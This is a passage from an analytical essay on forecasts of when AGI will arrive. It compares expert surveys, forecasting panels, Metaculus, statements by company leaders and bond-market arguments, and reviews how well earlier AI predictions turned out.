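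In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but any who think AGI already exists probably did not consider the two questions together.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

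The experts' forecast nearest to 2030 is an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, so their chance for 2030 must be lower. A footnote in the published summary defines AGI more strictly than the main text, requiring AI to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone using the footnote's definition would have given a later date.

Another set of answers helps explain why the panel's dates are late. The Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. At the start of the survey, METR's best measurement was 1.5 hours. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the median expert was predicting a marked slowdown. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours, close to what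 all three groups expected for the end of the year. A forecaster who thinks the experts were wrong to expect this slowdown has a reason to expect AGI earlier too.

The panel expects AI to have very large effects well before its date for AGI. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture or something greater, and another 35% that it would be comparable to electricity. These are averages and the AGI dates are medians, so the comparison is rough. But the experts seem to think that AI could transform society without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI. Such a transformation would satisfy a broad expectation that AI will make the world very unusual.

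Portfolio reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. Narayanan estimated current use at no more than 3.5%, so the experts foresee at least a fivefold increase. That would be rapid adoption, but people would still do more than four-fifths of their work without AI.

An earlier LEAP question was directly about 2030, but its result was easy to misread. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each description as the best match. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported 23% for rapid progress, which readers could mistake for a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explained why that reading is wrong, and the Institute revised its wording.

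Experts could expect 23% of the panel to call progress rapid for two different reasons. They may think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognise it, or they may be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid anyway. The question about AGI also depends on the panel's judgement, but using a majority vote reduces this problem.

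Superforecasters know how to estimate probabilities but may lack technical knowledge, and their experience of ordinary politics may make them too ready to assume that little will change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% for a future in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. The two groups may therefore disagree more about whether such AI is coming than about what it would do. In the 2026 panel, by contrast, the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts.

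### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the forecasts into a community median. Its best-known AGI question is about the first "general AI system". To count, a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it can send text, images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a suitable robot
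- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

A separate question about "weakly general" AI has lower requirements. The system must pass an easier Turing test, solve language puzzles that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore every room in an old Atari game.

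In 2020 the community's median forecast put general AI about 50 years away, and by early 2025 the median date was 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts for 80,000 Hours. By early 2026 the median had moved later, to about 2033, and by 26 July it had moved earlier again, to October 2032. The median for weakly general AI was then August 2028. These figures imply that the community gave general AI somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and weakly general AI somewhat more.

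Checkable criteria tend to make a platform's dates earlier, as Sarma and colleagues argue, but some of these criteria may make them later. Leading models were already scoring in the high 80s on MMLU by 2024, so the remaining wait is largely for robotics and for someone to run a long Turing test. The question on weakly general AI also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT papers, so a model trained on much of the internet might have the skill and still not qualify.

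People who forecast AI in their free time are probably more interested in it than most, and many work in technology. They can also see the community median before they answer, so they may anchor on it. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have already closed, but most of those were shorter-range and better specified. Real-money markets give people a reason to be accurate, but a bet on 2035 ties up money for years. Few people trade on such distant questions, so a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could move the price.

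### What company leaders have predicted

The people who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates, though often without a probability.

| Date of statement | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Human-level AGI most likely in 2025, with an average date of 2028 |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days" |
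| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| October 2025 | Altman | A goal of fully automated AI research by March 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 50% chance by the end of the decade of AI with all human cognitive abilities |
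| January 2026 | Amodei | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years |

These statements are not directly comparable. Two thousand days from September 2024 ends in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, so Altman's phrase allows for superintelligence several years after Amodei's date for powerful AI. Altman's date for automated research is a company goal, and he has reasons to set it early. Amodei's "as early as" gives the early end of his range, while Legg and Hassabis gave medians.

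By September 2026, some leaders were talking as if AI had begun to reach the milestones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that GPT-6 Astra might begin the era of AGI, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry" and called for a slower pace. Altman told his staff he was also open to slowing down.

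These company leaders all have a commercial interest in sounding confident, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire more easily. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vague promises about a distant future keep investors interested because nobody can check them. Altman's forecast of "a few thousand days" fits that description quite well, but anyone will be able to check Anthropic's date by the spring of 2027, and a company that only wanted attention could have chosen a safer year.

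Company leaders' early dates for AGI may owe more to self-selection than to salesmanship. People who think AGI is near are more likely to found a company to build it, so we would expect the leaders of these companies to give early dates even if they were honest. Legg made his forecast in 2011, only a year after co-founding DeepMind, when the company had little to sell, and his date has hardly moved since. His consistency is evidence that he believes the forecast, but not that it is correct.

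Leaders also know about models that the public has not seen. METR's findings at Anthropic show that this can matter, since the unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. But the leaders of rival companies have similar information and still give dates several years apart. Outside experts differ from the leaders even more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Institute's first paper on LEAP, found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

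Sarma and colleagues compare the more than $300 billion that large technology firms planned to invest in 2025 with Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, which received about $500 million over a decade. Spending is harder to fake than a prediction, but a company can spend heavily without thinking AGI is likely. If success would be worth $5 trillion to it, investing $200 billion for a 10% chance is a good bet. It may also spend because it fears a competitor getting there first. The firms that spend the most also often make the boldest forecasts, so the money and the forecasts are not independent evidence.

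### What interest rates could reveal

Bond markets offer a way to learn what investors expect without asking them. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save at all. Either belief should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard approximation is

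r ≈ ρ + θg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and x is close to zero, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, the real rate would be 31%.

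Investors are uncertain, and a bond's price is an average over the possible futures, so the effect on today's rates should be smaller. The table assumes that growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% after five years, and uses the same values for ρ and θ.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 6.6% |

A 40% chance would more than double the yield, which would be hard to miss, but a 10% chance would add less than one percentage point, which ordinary changes in monetary policy can easily do. Real yields on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% a year later, mostly before ChatGPT appeared and while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. They stayed near 2% through 2024 and 2025. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that markets did not expect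 transformative AI within 30 years.

They prefer interest rates to share prices because it is unclear how transformative AI would affect shares. It could raise profits greatly, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and shareholders would gain nothing if AI killed them. A high price for Nvidia's shares mainly shows that investors expect AI to be profitable, and they can expect that while also expecting the economy to grow by only 2% or 3% a year.

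*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell, including on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made transformative AI seem more likely. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an economy of abundance.

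The fall in yields is surprising, but it is weak evidence about what investors think of AI. There were few major releases in those two years, and over several weeks bond yields also react to inflation figures and central banks. Investors knew that new models were coming, so a good model could still have disappointed them. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs while its owners get rich may also save more, which lowers yields even if total output is about to grow very fast. An economic model with one typical household, such as the one Andrews and Farboodi use, can't represent this effect. The releases they studied also came before the coding agents of 2026.

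Some people reject this approach because they think the market is wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone confident of this can profit by borrowing at today's low rates or betting against long-term bonds. But a fund manager who made that bet in 2023 might have lost clients long before it paid off, and money won shortly before extinction is worthless. The argument works better as a challenge to individuals. Someone who claims to expect transformative AI by 2030 but still saves for retirement in the usual way may not fully believe it.

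Interest rates also provide little evidence about milestones short of explosive growth. They could stay low even if AI had automated AI research inside a few companies, or if governments had ordered a halt. Low yields are therefore much stronger evidence against 30% growth by the early 2030s than against a very unusual world.

### What RAND's review says about reliability

Sarma and colleagues rated the robustness of the signals that forecasters use. They define robustness as consistency and independence, not accuracy. They gave high ratings to the growth in computing, the growth in investment and the general shift toward earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact.

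Nobody can check forecasts of AGI against the outcome until AGI exists. AI researchers understand the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters are practiced at forecasting but know less about the technology. The review finds no evidence on which kind of knowledge matters more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade each other about AI risk and still disagreed substantially at the end.

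The review treats the shift toward earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, on prediction platforms and in models based on computing power. These sources are less independent than that implies. ChatGPT impressed both researchers and Metaculus users, and many of them read the same forecasts. The review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The review uses both definitions of HLMI, so its survey figures are worth checking against the originals.

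### Definitions and real disagreement

We can convert AI Impacts' medians into chances for 2030 by assuming the same chance of arrival every year. This assumption fits the 2023 survey well. It gives 11% for HLMI by 2027 and 10% for the automation of all occupations by 2037, and the survey's own figure was 10% for both.

| Forecast | Event | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | about 5% |
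| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | about 20% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The panel agrees that AGI exists | under 20% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the robot test | under 50% |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | about 50% |
| Legg, December 2025 | Minimal AGI | over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | over 50% |

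Changes in wording within a single survey of researchers move the chance from 20% to 5% and the median date by 56 years. The delay between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it also matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten years from then for AI to actually do half of those jobs.

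Early dates and late medians can also be compatible. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The researchers whose median was 2047 had given a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

However, definitions don't explain all of the spread, because people don't always give higher chances to easier milestones. Doing every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, is harder than meeting the Institute's definition of AGI. Yet the researchers gave it at least as high a chance by 2030 as the LEAP experts gave to AGI. Hassabis also sets a demanding standard, and his 50% is at least 30 percentage points above the panel's figure. The Institute's cost limit and its requirement that AGI be on sale could explain some of that difference, but probably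 not most of it.

People also disagree when they answer the same question. LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half the variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

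Much of the spread in median dates therefore comes from definitions, since a change of wording can add half a century. For the chance of reaching a milestone by 2030, real disagreement seems to matter more. In these figures, rewording the question changes the researchers' estimates by about 15 percentage points, while asking different people about roughly similar milestones changes the estimates by 30 or more.

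## How earlier forecasts turned out

Informed people disagree by 30 percentage points about 2030, so it would help to know who has been right before. The best-known early predictions of human-level AI were far too optimistic. Since about 2022, forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Their record on AI's effects on work and politics is mixed, and nobody has a record on AGI itself.

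### Predictions from the 1950s to 2012

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person could do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Stuart Armstrong and two co-authors, examines five famous claims, including the plan for the Dartmouth workshop and the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It finds that experts are generally overconfident.

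Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people repeat the boldest ones. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as made the famous early predictions. His results suggest that most computer scientists at the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Forecasts often differed by fifty years, and 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed had clustered around a similar range, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failed group leaves out nearly everyone who gave a late date. A 1970 prediction that AI would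 arrive in 2050, for example, could not have been proved wrong by 2012.

The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from misreading a spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option, rather than whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

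| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people working on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. Self-selection could explain this, as it could for company leaders. The table does not show which group was more accurate, since most of the dates had not yet come.

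Armstrong and Sotala also argue, independently of the spreadsheet, that experts judge best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. AGI forecasters have never had that feedback on when AGI will arrive, but they now get it every few months on benchmarks, time horizons and revenue, so they can at least correct those parts of their forecasts. They have also stopped predicting that AGI is a constant number of years away, as the large fall in the Metaculus median since 2020 shows.

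### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts were asked 172 questions. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 whose answers were known. In its report, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute found that both groups had badly underestimated AI on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

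| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about other technologies. In 2024, making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. So these forecasters underestimated progress in AI in particular, not technical progress in general.

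Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Readers would therefore do better to trust a group's median than a typical member's forecast, and should ask for a good reason when a forecast departs from the trend.

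Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions did not show whose views about the distant future to believe, although the Institute had hoped it would. The correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts were made by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. Several came from LEAP, the Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

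| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
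| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still much too low. His forecast that the time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. His forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done somewhat better, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

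The Institute similarly said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which mathematicians have yet to validate, would come 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

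Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also paid too little attention to how benchmark scores grow. A score of 2% that doubles every year reaches 32% in four years, but someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each year will predict 10%. He thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

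Todd suggests allowing one to three times as long as company leaders predict, because what they said would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen. But a check covering only 18 months can't show that a prediction will take three years, because the prediction would just look unfinished. The correction is also much less useful for larger claims. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years, and applying the correction gives any date from early 2027 to early 2031.

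### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario by estimating how fast the world has moved compared with the scenario. If the world takes 16 months to reach a level that the scenario reached in 12, it is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace at 65%, counting only quantitative measures. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them.

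Part of the rise may have occurred because the second grading dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the computing forecasts for late 2025. One benchmark forecast was that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close but slightly late, scoring 82% at the end of September.

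The results for individual predictions varied widely:

- **Revenue** ran ahead. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.
- **Coding uplift** was far behind in the first grading, with a score of 17%. One of the graders explained at Second Thoughts that this described the pace of progress, not the level of uplift. It was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about how large uplift had been to begin with.
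- **The American race** was closer than predicted. The scenario put the leader's rivals three to nine months behind, but the first grading found a lead of zero to two months, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.
- **China** was a miss. In the scenario's account of mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The group saw no sign of this, though it was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind.
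- **Public attention** was the largest error. The survey that the group had chosen as its measure showed no increase in concern.

The group wondered whether a different survey would have been a better test, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That is plausible, given the bills and Senate hearings of 2026. But the original result should count, because forecasters who can choose a new measure after a miss can explain away almost any error.

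Kokotajlo uses the pace to make a new forecast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The choice of measures can therefore move the date by more than half a year. The authors should also have expected a pace below 100%, since they had described the scenario as faster than most of the futures they considered likely. By November they thought the acceleration of AI research had overtaken the scenario.

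### Benchmarks and effects on the world

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. He was partly right about AI, which learned to match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding particular abnormalities in scans. But he was wrong about jobs, because radiologists' work includes much more than those tasks.

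Later forecasts went wrong in a similar way. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. The errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias. Prieto warns that some questions had little to do with AI progress, such as computing questions about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

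Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, which allows a more direct comparison. The group was unusually optimistic, since half of them expected machines that could do every task better than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
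| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group's forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks. The group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if the forecasters had started from that figure and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range many of them used, they would have predicted only $19 billion. They overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

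Forecasts of AI's effects have erred in both directions. The money in AI and its everyday use grew faster than most people expected, while bold forecasts about jobs and politics mostly failed. In a 2021 post called "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as a clear failure.

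Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026. Someone correcting a forecast for 2030 should therefore expect measurable capabilities sooner, but this record is no reason to expect mass unemployment sooner.

### Why eighteen months count for little

The recent results contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. If the four AI results in the persuasion tournament were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.2% using the experts' probabilities and 0.003% using the superforecasters', so the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the average probabilities, the evidence favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

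That greatly affects how much readers should change their forecasts. One of the tournament's open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%, so someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have said 5%. Evidence favoring the experts by 2.5 to 1 raises the weight on their forecast to 72% and the combined forecast to about 7%. Both groups' forecasts are now out of date, but the calculation shows how little one surprise should change a forecast.

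Most of Todd's outcomes also share a cause, because they depended on whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue. People who bet that it would were right about many outcomes at once, but they would have been wrong about them if the trend had stopped. The same bet did not always succeed in earlier periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones that AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace about right.

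Many forecasters also grade themselves. Todd scored his own predictions, the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, and the praise for Kokotajlo's 2021 post came from someone who was working with him. They are fairly open about misses, and self-grading is much better than never checking. But self-graders decide which predictions to include and how to count a near miss. Readers are also more likely to hear about a forecaster whose predictions came true than about the many who wrote similar posts and were wrong.

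Questions chosen for their clear answers, such as those about benchmark scores, may also be a poor guide to how well AI does real work, because AI companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks and the tasks are tidier. Epoch AI says Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about AGI largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks mean, rather than how fast scores will rise. Better forecasts of scores therefore can't settle which of them is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

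Finally, forecasters learn from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. A reader who moves the panel's latest forecast earlier because the panel used to predict slower progress than occurred may be repeating a correction the panel has already made.

### Carlini's test of confidence

Forecasters' overconfidence can show before anyone knows the answers. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each quantity, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. One question was what share of participants the best publicly available AI would beat in a major programming contest.

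In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) reports that people gave ranges so narrow that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens. If their confidence had been justified, about nine in ten would be right. Anyone with no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%". He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful.

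If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the true answer half the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Carlini's respondents would need to widen their ranges at least that much on the programming question. They were readers of one website, and professional forecasters may do better. Combining the ranges of a group also reduces overconfidence, because many narrow ranges in different places add up to a broad one. The test gives a reader who relies on a single forecaster a reason to widen that forecaster's range, both earlier and later.

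### Forecasts over many years

There is little good evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to check. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether it came true.

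Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so even a clear list of hits and misses is hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its predictions from 2018 to 2025. That record would be excellent for predictions made with 20% confidence and poor for predictions made with 90%.

The best long-range study avoids both problems. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people to estimate the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to particular borders over the same periods. He and his colleagues could not score the last answers until 2022, and they published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

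Each forecast's error was the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

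So long-range forecasting is possible, but expertise helps with some subjects and not others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of the study, finds that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew at longer range. It also suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. AI has changed much faster than borders do, so these results are weak support for precise AI forecasts, even only four years ahead.

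Most of the forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening in twenty-five. People who started at 10% or more usually gave lower long-term probabilities than constant risk implies, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. Someone who estimates the chance of AGI by 2030 and then adjusts it for 2050 could easily make the same mistake.

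The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. Specialists in nuclear weapons said 5% on average and the others 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, with an error of 0.01 against 0.06 over the ten- and twenty-five-year forecasts. If a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' error on the same forecasts would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Superforecasters are in a similar position with AI, because they earned their records when drastic changes were rare. Their records should count for less against drastic change by 2030 than against an ordinary political upset, though they are not a reason to expect drastic change.

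## How firmly to hold the view

No forecaster's record is good enough to settle the chance of a very unusual world by 2030. A reader who has arrived at a number, such as 40%, still has to decide how firmly to hold it. Someone who is "confident" about AI by 2030 could mean any of four things:

- They give it a high probability, such as 90%.
- Their plausible dates lie close together, for example between 2028 and 2032.
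- They don't expect new evidence to change their probability much, a property called resilience.
- Other well-informed people agree with them.

Two people can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence would change it. Suppose two doctors each give a treatment a 40% chance of helping the next patient. One has seen it help 4 patients out of 10, and the other has seen it help 400 out of 1,000. If it helps the next patient, the first doctor's figure rises to 5 out of 11, or about 45%, while the second doctor's stays at about 40%. Nobody who forecasts AI has anything like the second doctor's evidence.

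The forecast from 80,000 Hours combines a moderate probability with very little resilience. It divides the future into three scenarios, assuming no major pause.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | AI has transformative effects within a few years, perhaps as early as 2027 |
| Medium | 30% | Progress starts to slow around 2029, but transformative AI still arrives before 2036 |
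| Others, including long | 30% | In the long version, AI masters clearly defined tasks but not messy ones, and life stays fairly normal for decades |

The author says these figures can move by 25 points from day to day. Taken literally, that puts the chance of the fast scenario anywhere between 15% and 65%. Even 15% is above the article's 10% floor for AGI before 2030, so the author is much surer that the chance is substantial than of how large it is.

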